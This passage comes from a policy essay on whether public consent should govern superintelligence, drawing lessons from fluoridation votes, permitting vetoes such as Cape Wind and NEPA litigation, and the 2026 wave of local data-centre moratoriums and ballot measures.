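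Sapolsky's account implies that a campaign can change which side has the majority. Someone who worries about uninformed voters therefore has to consider what voters hear during the campaign as well as what they know when it begins. Voters who start out knowing little and ask their dentist may decide better than voters who study leaflets from both sides.

### Rational ignorance

The economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why voters might not study the question. Learning takes time and one vote hardly ever changes the result, so staying uninformed can be sensible for each person, even if everyone in town would be better off if voters were informed. Economists call this rational ignorance.

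Suppose the right decision on fluoride would save your family 500 dollars in dental bills. If 10,000 other people are each equally likely to vote either way, your vote has about a 0.8% chance of breaking a tie, so it is worth about 4 dollars to you. If each of them has a 52% chance of voting yes, that chance falls below one in 300,000, and your vote is worth a fraction of a cent. By contrast, you alone decide which toothpaste to use. Voters who care about the whole town have more to gain from studying the issue, because they also count the benefit to other families, but they still have little influence when the vote is unlikely to be close.

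Rational ignorance is consistent with voters' habit of keeping whatever is already in the water, which takes no research and is a reasonable shortcut if nothing has obviously gone wrong. It is also consistent with the swings in opinion during campaigns, since people who hold an opinion loosely can change it easily.

But Downs's argument doesn't explain the recent bans well. In Tennessee, each member of a nine-person committee had a real chance of casting the deciding vote, and so had good reason to study the bill, yet four voted for the ban. Utah's legislators had staff, hearings and a letter from the American Dental Association, and still passed a ban. Legislators had more incentive to learn about fluoridation than ordinary voters did, but many still went against the experts, presumably because they also had values, party loyalties and doubts of their own. Downs's argument is a good reason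 to use a citizens' assembly of the kind Landemore and Tang propose, where each member has real influence and time to study, but a weaker reason to prefer a legislature.

### How far the comparison goes

Decisions about fluoridation are local and mostly reversible. If Portland rejects it, Salina can still approve it, and researchers can later compare the children's teeth. After Calgary stopped fluoridating, its children had more tooth decay than those in Edmonton, which had continued. Calgary saw the results and started again. A single global decision on superintelligence would leave no comparison group, and an approval that ended in disaster could not be reversed.

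People who dislike a town's decision can also buy fluoride toothpaste or bottled water. Fluoride tablets were another option for decades, although the Food and Drug Administration moved in late 2025 to restrict them for young children. No one could opt out of living with an uncontrolled superintelligence. The compulsion that troubled Lederberg would therefore be much greater, which strengthens the case for asking people first.

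The biggest difference is in expert opinion. When Portland voted, most dental and medical authorities agreed that fluoridation was safe, and voters who thought the profession was split were mistaken. Experts do disagree about superintelligence. Max Tegmark's and Dean Ball's estimates of the chance of disaster differ by a factor of thousands, and in the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll the people who knew most about what AI can already do were the most likely to want it stopped or delayed. A voter who sees experts disagreeing and chooses to wait is, for now, choosing what the Statement's first condition requires.

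Requiring public consent would be harder to defend if nearly all scientists later became convinced that superintelligence was safe. A few would surely still object, and a campaign could give them half the airtime. Portland refused fluoride for the fourth time after hearing from a largely united profession for more than half a century. A public that had never lived with superintelligence might refuse it too, and the cures and discoveries it gave up could be worth far more than fluoride's benefit of a quarter of a tooth per child.

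## How housing and energy permitting lets minorities block projects

About 60% of those who voted on fluoride in Portland rejected it, but a few dozen people can stop an American apartment building or wind farm, even in places where most voters want more homes and cleaner power. Critics who say a public consent requirement would create a vetocracy are usually thinking of projects like these.

### How a project gets stopped

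Some projects can be built by right, which means they only have to meet published rules. Others need discretionary approval, which means officials decide case by case and may refuse. A building with more homes than the zoning allows usually needs discretionary approval.

Officials then notify the neighbours and hold a public hearing. In Massachusetts the notice goes to the owners of nearby land, so a landlord hears about the project but a tenant may not. The board can refuse the project, or postpone its decision and ask the developer for another traffic study.

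Large projects may also need an environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions, including decisions to approve private projects. Minor actions are exempt. If the effects are small or unknown, the agency writes an environmental assessment, and if they are likely to be significant, it writes a much longer environmental impact statement. The agency publishes a draft of the impact statement and has to respond to public comments in the final version. Clean Air Task Force (2026) gives the legal time limits as one year for an assessment and two years for most impact statements.

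In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 environmental impact statements, most under 15 pages (Bennon and Wilson 2023, *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*). Between 2003 and 2012, the Department of Energy's statements took 33 months and cost $5.8 million on average.

Opponents can then sue. Under NEPA, a judge can halt a project because the agency's study left something out, but not because the project would be harmful. The agency has to fix the study, so even a plaintiff who wins may get only a delay.

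Opponents can stop a project through delay even if they lose in court. Suppose a developer has spent $20 million on land and plans, pays 10% a year to finance that money, and expects a profit of $5 million. After about two years and four months of delay, the financing costs would use up the whole profit. Lawsuits over solar farms that went to appeal typically took two years or more, according to Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*.

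### 495 homes on a car park

The department store Nordstrom used the car park at 469 Stevenson Street in central San Francisco for valet parking. CEQAnet's *469 Stevenson Street Project* describes the developer Build Inc.'s plan to replace its 176 spaces with a 27-storey tower of about 495 homes. The city's case number for the project dates from 2017.

The Planning Commission certified the environmental report, which California's version of NEPA required, on 29 July 2021. TODCO, a local affordable housing group, appealed on 27 August (Seifel Consulting's *Supplemental Analysis of 469 Stevenson Street*, 2022). On 26 October the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, voted eight to three to reverse the certification (San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Motion M21-146*, 2021). The mayor, London Breed, called the decision a "perfect example" of how the city had got into a housing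 crisis (The Real Deal's *SF supervisors reject Build's "Monster on Sixth Street," drawing mayor's ire*, 2021).

Officially, the supervisors were deciding only whether the environmental report was adequate, but according to the local news site 48 Hills, they mostly discussed whether expensive new flats would push out nearby low-income residents. Displacement is a reasonable concern for a city, but an environmental appeal is an odd way to settle it.

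The developer kept the basic design, and the city added material on displacement, historic buildings and ground conditions. In November 2022 the California Department of Housing and Community Development warned that any further delay might count as bad faith under state housing law (*469 Stevenson*, 2022). The Planning Commission approved the tower on 20 April 2023, under what SFist (2023) describes as heavy pressure from state officials. Nobody appealed before the deadline in May, according to the City and County of San Francisco (2023).

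The property blog SocketSite (2023) had mocked headlines saying that the supervisors had killed the project, and predicted a delay of six months to a year. The project did survive, but the new approval took almost 18 months. In that time the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to almost 5%. The supervisors had no control over interest rates, but the delay exposed the project to the increase, so a tower that made financial sense in 2021 might no longer have done so in 2023.

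A small group filed the appeal, but a majority of elected supervisors granted it, so this case is not a pure minority veto. The case was also unusual. TODCO's director told 48 Hills he couldn't remember the last time the board had done this to a project of that type and size.

### Cape Wind

Cape Wind was a $2.5 billion plan to build up to 130 turbines in Nantucket Sound, off Massachusetts. It would have been the first offshore wind farm in the United States. Most of the dates here come from *Massachusetts Cape Wind*, by the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leases the federal seabed. The information on state permits comes from Windpower Engineering & Development.

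| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2001 | The developer applies to the Army Corps of Engineers |
| November 2004 | The Corps publishes a draft impact statement |
| 2005 | Congress gives offshore wind to another agency |
| 2009 | Massachusetts issues its permits |
| 2010 | The developer obtains a federal lease |
| December 2014 | The developer misses a deadline to finish raising money and start building |
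| January 2015 | Two utilities cancel their contracts to buy the power |
| 2016 | A state board declines to extend the 2009 permits |
| December 2017 | The developer gives up |

According to Banker & Tradesman, opponents brought more than 30 challenges in courts and agencies over the life of the project, and Cape Wind won most of them. North American Windpower's *Cape Wind Officially Pulls The Plug* reports the developer's claims that wealthy waterfront homeowners had paid for much of the opposition and that a fossil fuel billionaire had led it. This is the losing side's account, but CommonWealth Beacon also concluded that a strategy of "delay, delay, delay" had worked. The company's president, Jim Gordon, had put in more than $100 million of his own money.

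The utilities had agreed to buy 77.5% of the farm's output, and without those contracts the farm had no reliable buyers. In 2014 investors had committed about 60% of the cost, according to National Geographic, and the company expected to raise the rest by the end of the year.

Power Magazine blames the price of Cape Wind's power. The utilities would have paid 18.7 cents per kilowatt-hour at first, more than twice what they were paying for onshore wind. The price would then have risen 3.5% a year, to about 30 cents in the last year of a 15-year contract. The contracts also let Cape Wind extend its deadline by six months for a deposit of $645,000, which is so little for a $2.5 billion project that money was probably a bigger problem than time by then. Years of lawsuits may well have put investors off, but the price of the power may have too.

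Congress, not opponents, caused some of the earlier delay by changing the agency in charge after the Corps had published its draft.

### From Fukuyama to *Abundance*

Fukuyama developed his 2013 argument about vetocracy in *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014). He mainly described institutions, especially the power of American courts and interest groups over work that other countries leave to civil servants.

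In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley argued that lawyers who keep adding procedures exaggerate how much these make government legitimate and stop special interests from capturing it. Each new step takes time, and the people best able to use it are often the same organised interests it was supposed to restrain. He also argued that a government loses legitimacy when it can't get things done. If Bagley is right, hearings and comment periods may do less to make superintelligence legitimate than their supporters hope.

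Two books from 2025 brought the argument to a wider public. In *Abundance*, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson blame liberals for rules that make homes and clean energy scarce in the places liberals govern. Marc Dunkelman's *Why Nothing Works* traces the problem to progressives, who once trusted strong public authorities to build things but after the 1960s worked mainly to protect people from those authorities. As a result, the book argues, so many people gained the power to say no that projects stalled.

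California's high-speed railway, one of the examples in *Abundance*, has been delayed for years despite public consent. In 2008 about 53% of the state's voters approved nearly $10 billion in bonds for it, but it has yet to carry a passenger. After the vote, the project still had to go through years of environmental reviews, land purchases and lawsuits, and it needed far more money than voters had approved.

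Some of the best evidence for this diagnosis comes from road building. Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a mile of American interstate highway more than tripled between the 1950s and the early 1990s, while the prices of labour and materials hardly changed. They think part of the reason is that citizens gained more power to demand changes, which they call "citizen voice". Costs rose most where people were richer, and roads built after 1970 had more bends and more structures such as bridges. But a road that curves around a neighbourhood may be worth the extra money.

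### Who speaks at hearings

For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Einstein, Palmer and Glick read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. They recorded everyone who spoke about a proposal for more than one home and matched about 83% of the 3,123 speakers to the voter register. The speakers were about eight years older than other voters on average, and 43% were women, compared with 51% of other voters. In Arlington, the one town where the researchers checked property records, 78% of speakers owned their homes, compared with 61% of the town.

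Of the comments, 63% opposed the project, 15% supported it and the rest were neutral. In a 2010 statewide vote, 56% of voters in the same cities and towns opposed repealing Chapter 40B, a law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. Even in Cambridge, where 80% voted to keep the law, only 40% of comments supported new housing.

Excluding neutral comments, about 81% of speakers at the meetings were opposed, while 44% of voters wanted to repeal the law. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the voters were judging a general policy rather than a particular building near their homes, as the speakers were. Someone could sincerely want more affordable housing and still think that one tower was badly designed. Nobody polled the towns on the individual projects, so the study doesn't prove that the speakers were outnumbered on each one.

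Einstein and colleagues explain who turns up to speak by how a project's effects are distributed. Traffic and shadows affect a few people who already live nearby, while slightly lower rents are spread across a whole region. Many of the future residents live in another town and can't vote where the project would be built. Among those who spoke, neither age nor sex predicted who would oppose a project, so recruiting younger speakers might not help much.

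In two cases from the minutes, neighbours' objections led developers to shrink or withdraw their projects. In Cambridge a developer wanted to turn an abandoned warehouse into four homes. After neighbours objected, he paid for parking and ground studies and returned three months later with a plan for three homes, each with twice as many parking spaces. In Worcester another developer cut a plan from 36 homes to 24, found the neighbours just as hostile, and withdrew it. These cities had unusually detailed minutes, so the two cases don't show how often this happens. In a separate survey of 115 American mayors, though, 60% said that a small group with strong views had more influence on housing than majority opinion.

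Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, used AI to transcribe more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities. About one registered voter in a thousand speaks in a given year. Of those who spoke, 62% were non-Hispanic white, compared with 46% of other voters. Meetings about land use drew larger crowds. When cities stopped letting people speak remotely, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers didn't clearly change.

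They also found that only about 1% of council votes fail, and 87% are unanimous. But the failed votes don't include projects that developers withdrew, like the one in Worcester, or never proposed because they expected a fight. Hearings may therefore block more projects than the 1% suggests.

### How much opposition wind farms face

Polls typically find that more than 80% of Americans support more wind power. Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues examined 1,184 American wind projects from 2000 to 2016 in *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (2023). They collected almost 36,000 newspaper articles, including some about Canadian projects, and counted a project as opposed if at least three articles described protests, lawsuits, attempts to pass laws blocking it, or hostile letters to the editor.

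By this measure 17% of the American projects met opposition. The share rose from 13% in the first half of the period to 19% in the second, and it was 31% in the Northeast. Opponents went to court over 68% of the opposed projects. The median protest had 23 people, among those whose size newspapers reported. Heatmap's *It's Too Easy to Block a Wind Farm in America* quotes Leah Stokes saying that about one project in ten met opposition in the early 2000s and nearly one in four did by 2016.

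These figures are smaller than the headline suggests. Most of the wind farms met no recorded opposition, and many of the opposed ones went ahead. When 23 people protest, many neighbours who stayed at home may agree with them. More than half of the opposed projects faced attempts to pass laws against them, and when a county council passes such a law, local voters may well support it.

The sample probably also misses some successful vetoes. Developers usually register a project with the federal energy statistics agency once they have a contract to sell the power, so the data leave out many projects that died early. Stokes and colleagues added 25 opposed projects from another study, and opposition or other problems had ended all but one of them.

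The researchers also found more opposition to wind farms in whiter areas. They call this "energy privilege" because delaying wind farms keeps fossil fuel plants running near poorer communities. Inside Climate News' *Is Race a Major Factor Behind Opposition to Wind Farms?* reports that experts disagree about how much this finding means. The argument that permitting lets minorities block projects doesn't depend on it.

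### How long reviews take and how often opponents sue

The median time to complete a federal environmental impact statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). These times run from the agency's formal notice to the final statement, so they leave out earlier negotiations and later lawsuits. About 99% of federal reviews take a shorter form than an impact statement.

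Researchers disagree about lawsuits mainly because they count different things.

| What the researchers counted | Share that opponents took to court |
|---|---|
| All federal decisions under NEPA | About 1 in 450 |
| All impact statements | About 20% |
| Impact statements for large energy and transport projects, 2010–2018 | 28% |
| Solar projects with impact statements, 2009–2023 | 12 of 32 |
| Wind projects with impact statements, 2009–2023 | 8 of 16 |

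John Ruple and Kayla Race produced the first estimate, David Adelman and Robert Glicksman the second, and Bennon and Wilson the third, which is based on 355 projects. Bennon and Wilson object that the first figure includes an enormous number of trivial decisions. They are right that it is a poor guide to power lines, 31% of which opponents took to court, but it is fair evidence against the view that lawyers hold up everything the government does.

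All 355 of these projects had finished their impact statements by 2018, but by autumn 2022, 47% were in operation and sponsors had abandoned 14%. Bennon and Wilson say that NEPA gives a "widely distributed veto power" to people with the motivation and money to sue. Solar farms took 2.4 years to review and ended up in court 64% of the time, compared with 9.6 years and 26% for new highways. Bennon and Wilson suggest that private investors can't wait that long, so they accept a thinner study and a higher risk of a lawsuit, while highway departments spend public money and can keep revising.

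Resources for the Future, a research institute, studied how the lawsuits affected renewable energy projects. Developers and agencies won 18 of the 22 cases against solar farms that had impact statements. Of the 24 solar, wind and geothermal projects that faced lawsuits, the cases helped end three and seriously delayed six more. But solar and wind projects that faced lawsuits took about as long to develop overall as those that didn't. This may be partly because some developers kept building during the appeals.

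Many of the solar lawsuits came in a burst after the government rushed approvals in 2010 and 2011 so developers could qualify for stimulus money. The institute found no solar lawsuits against the main federal land agency after 2014. Opponents had lost most of their cases, and developers may also have got better at choosing sites and talking to local people first.

### Other reasons projects are late

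Objectors don't necessarily cause all of a project's delays. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause. Resources magazine reports that reviews took about 27 months for solar projects and 45 for wind, compared with an average of 54 for all impact statements, and that much of the waiting happens outside the review process.

One such wait is for a connection to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant finished in 2023 had asked to connect about five years earlier. Grid operators have to study how each plant would affect the network and decide who pays for upgrades. This can take years even when no neighbour objects.

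Understaffed agencies are another cause. Earlier research that Bennon and Wilson describe attributes slow reviews to high turnover and inadequate budgets. Removing a hearing doesn't help much if the agency lacks the staff to do the review. The Council on Environmental Quality also warns that its figures include pauses, which may come from the applicant, the agency or Congress.

The procedures also exist for good reasons. Highway builders displaced more than a million Americans in the first two decades of the interstate system, many of them poor or black, and most of them had no realistic way to object. A majority vote might not have protected them either, since far more people wanted the roads.

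More recently, in 2010, the Quechan Tribe argued that the government had approved a solar farm in California's Imperial Valley without properly consulting them, and a judge temporarily stopped the project. A new owner then moved it to nearby farmland that was less important to the tribe, and it went ahead there. That seems a better result than either side winning outright.

Bennon and Wilson think NEPA has probably been good for the environment overall. Some delays are worthwhile, and not all objectors are homeowners protecting their own interests.

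### Why a national vote is different

Even after these corrections, permitting and voting give power to different people. Hearings reflect the views of those who attend, and a lawsuit needs only one plaintiff who can show harm. Neither measures how many people would have welcomed the project. In a national vote, each person has one vote, however strongly they feel, so a group of 23 angry people would have only 23 votes.

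The evidence about permitting is therefore a weak argument against a referendum on superintelligence. The danger of such a vote is that a badly informed majority wins, as in some fluoridation votes, and hearings in Massachusetts have little bearing on that risk.

The Quechan Tribe could go to court because its rights didn't depend on winning an election. It would have had little chance of winning a national vote. A rule that stops minorities from blocking projects also stops them from protecting themselves. People who want a simple majority vote on superintelligence have to accept that the vote could override those who would lose most from the technology.

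Majorities sometimes block infrastructure too. In November 2021 about 59% of voters in Maine backed a measure to stop a power line that would carry Canadian hydroelectricity to Massachusetts. The developers sued, and in 2023 a jury found that they had done enough work to have the right to finish it. The route ran through forest in Maine, but most of the customers were in Massachusetts. A vote of both states together might have gone the other way, so the result depended on who could vote, as it did with Stockholm's congestion charge.

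### Who would use a veto over AI

The vetocracy objection is much stronger if consent means hearings, boards of stakeholders and a right to sue. Suppose an AI system would save each of 250 million adults $100 a year, and cost each of 50,000 translators $40,000. In total, the public would gain $25 billion and the translators would lose $2 billion. A translator should be willing to spend $1,000 fighting the system if that raised the chance of stopping it by 2.5 percentage points. Nobody else would spend $1,000 to save $100, even if success were certain. Most of the people at the hearing would therefore be translators, though they are only one adult in 5,000.

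The translators would have a real grievance, and society could easily afford to compensate them. But a veto would let them keep the system from everyone else, or sell their consent for far more than they had lost. Rival AI companies could also use the veto. A developer six months behind could fund a lawsuit against the leader and catch up while the case was in court. If Cape Wind's account of its opponents is right, a fossil fuel billionaire similarly led the fight against its wind farm.

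AI companies are much richer than a builder of four flats in Cambridge, and could hire lawyers and pack any hearing with supporters. Those advantages might help them win arguments, but Cape Wind won most of its cases and still never built a turbine. AI developers also depend heavily on private money, so on Bennon and Wilson's account they would be more like solar developers than highway departments. A model that waited 2.2 years for approval, the time a typical impact statement takes, would probably be out of date before anyone could use it.

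Permitting of this kind would be a poor way to make AI safe, though some people who fear superintelligence might welcome it because any delay reduces the risk for a while. Under NEPA, a judge checks whether the agency studied a project's effects properly, and an agency that has done so may approve a harmful project. Similar rules for AI could let through a dangerous system because its developer had done the paperwork well. They could also delay a harmless translation program whose impact study was missing a chapter.

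## Local bans on data centres and lawsuits to stop AI development

Americans have had no vote on superintelligence, but many have voted on data centres, the warehouses of servers that AI companies use to train and run their models. A large data centre needs land, electricity and permits, so a county board, a town's voters or a governor can refuse it. These refusals are the closest thing to a public veto over AI now used in the United States.

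### Hundreds of moratoriums

Most of the refusals are moratoriums. American local governments passed 173 in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025, according to figures from the legal researcher Michael Bommarito cited in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) had listed 222 moratoriums in 30 states by April, including some that were only proposals. About 207 of the 222 covered data centres. Among those that specified a length, the median was a year.

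Other counts differ widely. ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) includes permanent bans in its total, while Davis and Olson counted more than 300 communities later the same month. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counted at least 100 localities in late July, fewer than Bommarito counted for June alone. The totals are rough, but the rise within Bommarito's data is too steep to be a counting error.

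New York went further on 14 July, when its governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres. It pauses permits for up to a year for facilities that draw at least 50 megawatts, roughly the average use of 40,000 American homes (Jackson and Bernard, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Hochul did this by executive order, so neither the legislature nor the voters had to agree. Maine's legislature passed a pause until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for one project with strong local support.

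### The November votes

In 2026, up to 4 November, voters chose tighter controls in 46 of 47 local measures on data centres. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, takes these figures from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

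These refusals came from ballots, whereas at a zoning hearing a few dozen speakers can stop a block of flats that most of the town would accept. But data centres tend to get on the ballot where a dispute has already angered people, so 46 out of 47 is a poor guide to how a typical town would vote.

Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans in the midterm elections on 3 November (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). The states where Democrats gained the governorship hold 37% of the country's planned data centre capacity (Jassem, *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure*, 2026). Brad Carson, co-founder of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the results an earthquake for AI (Curi, *What we just witnessed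 was an AI earthquake*, 2026).

In an NBC exit poll cited in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), 56% of voters called data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. That figure may overstate opposition to data centres, because a voter who wanted more of them could have given the same answer. Democrats did well that day for other reasons as well.

### Project Sail

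A developer proposed a $17 billion data centre campus on about 830 acres of mostly wooded land near Newnan, in Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta. The campus would have 4.9 million square feet of floor space (Hansen, 2026, *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center*).

The county paused data centre development in 2025, and about 1,750 people signed a petition against Project Sail. The elected commissioners still approved the rezoning in the spring of 2026. In June one of them, Jeff Fisher, invited residents to hear why he had cast one of the deciding votes for it (White-Stevens, 2026, *Why Jeff Fisher Voted for the Project Sail Data Center*). In late August the same board unanimously rejected a second proposal, Project Oak (White-Stevens, 2026, *Fisher Explains Vote Against Project Oak Data Center*).

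That would normally have left Project Sail free to go ahead. But Georgia's constitution lets residents of a county this size force a vote on a local ordinance if 10% of registered voters sign a petition. Organisers collected more than 11,000 signatures in just over a month, and a probate judge cleared a special election for 12 January 2027 (Focal News' *Coweta County Residents Force January Vote on $17 Billion Data Center* (2026)). Voters will decide whether to undo the rezoning and whether to prohibit data centres throughout the county (White-Stevens' *Will Coweta Outlaw All Data Centers?* (2026)).

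The signatures only forced a vote, so the 11,000 people who signed could not block the project alone, as a successful plaintiff might. Turnout could still matter a lot, because a special election in January will probably draw fewer voters than the midterms did, and opponents have a stronger reason to vote.

Residents knew the size and price of Project Sail before they signed, but people elsewhere have often known less. Jackson and Bernard mention a guide from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which warns officials that a developer's application may describe a data centre only as "light industrial" or a technology park. A board that approves such an application has hardly given informed consent, let alone obtained the public's.

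If Coweta's voters undo the rezoning, the developer could argue that it already has a right to build. The developers of Maine's power line made that argument successfully after losing a referendum. The Coweta developer could also drop the project. In Howell Township, Michigan, the developer of a $1 billion campus linked to Meta withdrew its request after the township imposed a six-month moratorium.

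### What people object to

When DeKalb County, also in Georgia, paused data centres in July 2025, it cited diesel fumes from backup generators, demand for water, stormwater, noise and possible increases in electricity rates. Bommarito puts the continuous noise outside a large data centre at 75 to 85 decibels, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner. Once built, such a centre may employ only 50 to 150 people. But the most common stated reason for a moratorium is that local zoning rules have no category for data centres.

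One worry about data centres is that utilities will build power lines and generators for them and charge households for part of the cost. In Virginia, Dominion Energy asked for a rate increase of about 15%, which it attributed partly to data centres. Michigan's regulators responded to the same problem by approving terms that require one utility's largest customers to sign 15-year contracts and pay for at least 80% of the power they reserve.

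Campaigners also object to tax breaks and secrecy. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, criticises developers for rushing approvals through before residents can assess the risks. It also accuses technology companies of pushing AI into every part of life for profit, an objection that making data centres quieter would not address. Brookings likewise reports that some residents fear AI will take jobs or give large companies too much power. Ruddock's *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (2025) treats the fight against data centres as the real fight to pause AI.

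These objections differ in whether better terms would satisfy the person making them. Somebody worried about electricity bills might accept a data centre that paid for its own power plant, while somebody who expects AI to destroy their profession would not. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) examined the positions of 20 nominees for governor before the midterms. Nine wanted to pause construction and 11 wanted conditions. Even Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas and wants a pause, would end it once a new law gave communities a voice, protected household bills and stopped the tax incentives, none of which restricts what AI may do.

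A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez targets AI itself. It would halt large AI data centres nationwide until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that ensures people's safety and prosperity. Brookings says the bill has made little progress, partly because members of both parties fear falling behind China.

Most local refusals therefore look like objections to a building. Residents who vote against a data centre also lose very little access to AI. Someone in Monterey Park who voted for the ban can still use a chatbot that runs on servers in Texas. A vote against superintelligence would mean giving up whatever benefits it offered, so the 88% vote for the ban is weak evidence of how the same people would vote on superintelligence.

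The moratoriums are imprecise in other ways too. A data centre may hold bank records or films as well as AI models, and a ban on data centres affects all of them. Dean Ball complained that nobody could define superintelligence well enough to prohibit it. Local governments often haven't tried to define what they prohibit. Of the 348 moratorium texts that Bommarito analysed, 59% did not define the use they restricted, and 77% had no exemptions.

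### Developers go to court

In August 2026 the developer DC Blox sued Nashville over a data centre moratorium that stopped it from building beside the city's zoo. The company claimed that the city had singled it out and violated its constitutional rights to due process and equal protection. Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are 'Unconstitutional,' Lawsuits Claim* (2026) describes similar federal suits against Wixom, Michigan, and Urbana, Ohio, where the city had rejected a particular project.

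Developers who challenge a local ban in court start at a disadvantage. In 1926 the Supreme Court decided that judges should leave a zoning rule alone if reasonable people could disagree about it. In 2002 it held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle the landowners to compensation. But according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*, a local government needs a proper public purpose, such as protecting health or infrastructure, and can't discriminate. Fewer than a quarter of Bommarito's texts contain the findings that courts expect, so some towns could lose because they drafted their bans carelessly.

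Lawyers at the firm Vorys, who now represent the developer in Urbana, argued in April that a legal challenge is stronger if a town acted mainly because of political pressure. Officials may be refusing because the public is opposed, but the more plainly they say so, the weaker their defence becomes. A moratorium that must be justified by concerns about water or noise therefore differs slightly from a public consent requirement, under which the public's refusal is reason enough.

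Voters have had more freedom than officials. In the 1970s the city of Eastlake, Ohio, required a 55% supermajority of voters to approve any change in land use. A developer who wanted to build a block of flats challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1976, though developers could still challenge the result of a particular vote as arbitrary. Eastlake's rule was close to a full public consent requirement.

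A developer's lawsuit can lead a local government to drop a ban before a court rules. Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School told Heatmap News that these cases are fairly cheap for developers to bring and costly for local governments to defend. In May 2026, Hill County, Texas, adopted a moratorium that blocked an $80 million data centre. The company behind the project sued within weeks, and the county had dropped the moratorium by mid-July.

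### States that overrule their towns

Some states don't let towns pause data centre construction. Bommarito lists Virginia and Pennsylvania as states where local moratoriums are illegal. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, concluded that it could not impose a moratorium, so it ended by-right approval and now considers each new data centre individually. In 2025 West Virginia became the first state to pass a law specifically against local bans on data centres.

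Few other states have followed, although several have overruled local opposition to solar farms. Illinois, for example, forbids local bans on commercial solar power in farming and industrial areas. Pennsylvania has moved towards giving towns more say. McGuireWoods reports that under a new law there, a data centre needs the local government's consent before the state will issue its permits. A Pennsylvania town still can't freeze all applications, but it can apparently block each one. The law comes close to requiring public consent, except that the town council gives the consent instead of the voters. In Coweta, the equivalent body approved a project that voters may reject.

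The federal government has so far been cautious about overriding local bans. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to draft a law that would override many state rules on AI but leave state laws on data centre infrastructure alone, apart from general permitting reform. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* goes further and proposes wording that would let states and towns keep any rules stricter than the federal ones.

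### Whether refused projects stop or move

When one county blocks a data centre, it can still be built elsewhere. Suppose a developer is willing to build in any of 20 counties, and each has a 15% chance of approving the project, independently of the others. The chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. Cape Wind faced the reverse problem in Nantucket Sound, where it needed every approval for a single site.

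Construction has hardly slowed. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the research firm SemiAnalysis checked 21 gigawatts (GW) of projects in areas with local moratoriums and found that only three projects, totalling about 2.3 GW, were likely to be late. Many of the others already had legal protection or would not need the blocked permit until after the moratorium ended. The firm expected 38 GW of new American capacity in 2027. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts to subscribers, but much of the construction is already visible. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies 40 campuses around the world that are at an advanced stage and total more than 24 GW.

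Fortune (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, and that developers cancelled 25, up from six the year before. Yet the credit rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of spending by six of the biggest companies to $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Spending can rise despite the cancellations if developers build elsewhere. A developer that applies in three counties and builds in the one that agrees would add two projects to the count of cancellations, although the country would lose no data centre. But the totals would be the same if unrelated projects had replaced the cancelled ones, so they don't prove that any particular project moved.

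Projects that do move may go to places where people are less able to object. In Memphis, Tennessee, residents who already faced an unusually high risk of cancer feared that the turbines at xAI's data centre would make the air worse, and the civil rights organisation NAACP sued the company. If rich and well-organised towns refuse first, more data centres could be built in neighbourhoods where health risks are already high.

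Statewide refusals are harder to avoid than local ones because they cover every county at once. Texas, the largest American market, began an audit of requests to connect to its grid in August 2026 and froze environmental permits for data centres in September. Oregon extended its freeze in October. Davis and Olson report that New York's moratorium had delayed nearly 1 GW by the end of that month.

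The effect could be much larger in 2028. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62 GW that year, close to 30% of it in Texas, and builders have not started on most of it. The grid operator planned to finish the Texas audit on 10 December, so the state could lift the freeze soon afterwards. If Hinojosa instead keeps approvals on hold until new laws take effect, the freeze could last close to a year. Developers might then turn to other states, but few have as much room and power as Texas. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*, expects the new governors to push technology companies into negotiations, which seems more likely than a permanent halt.

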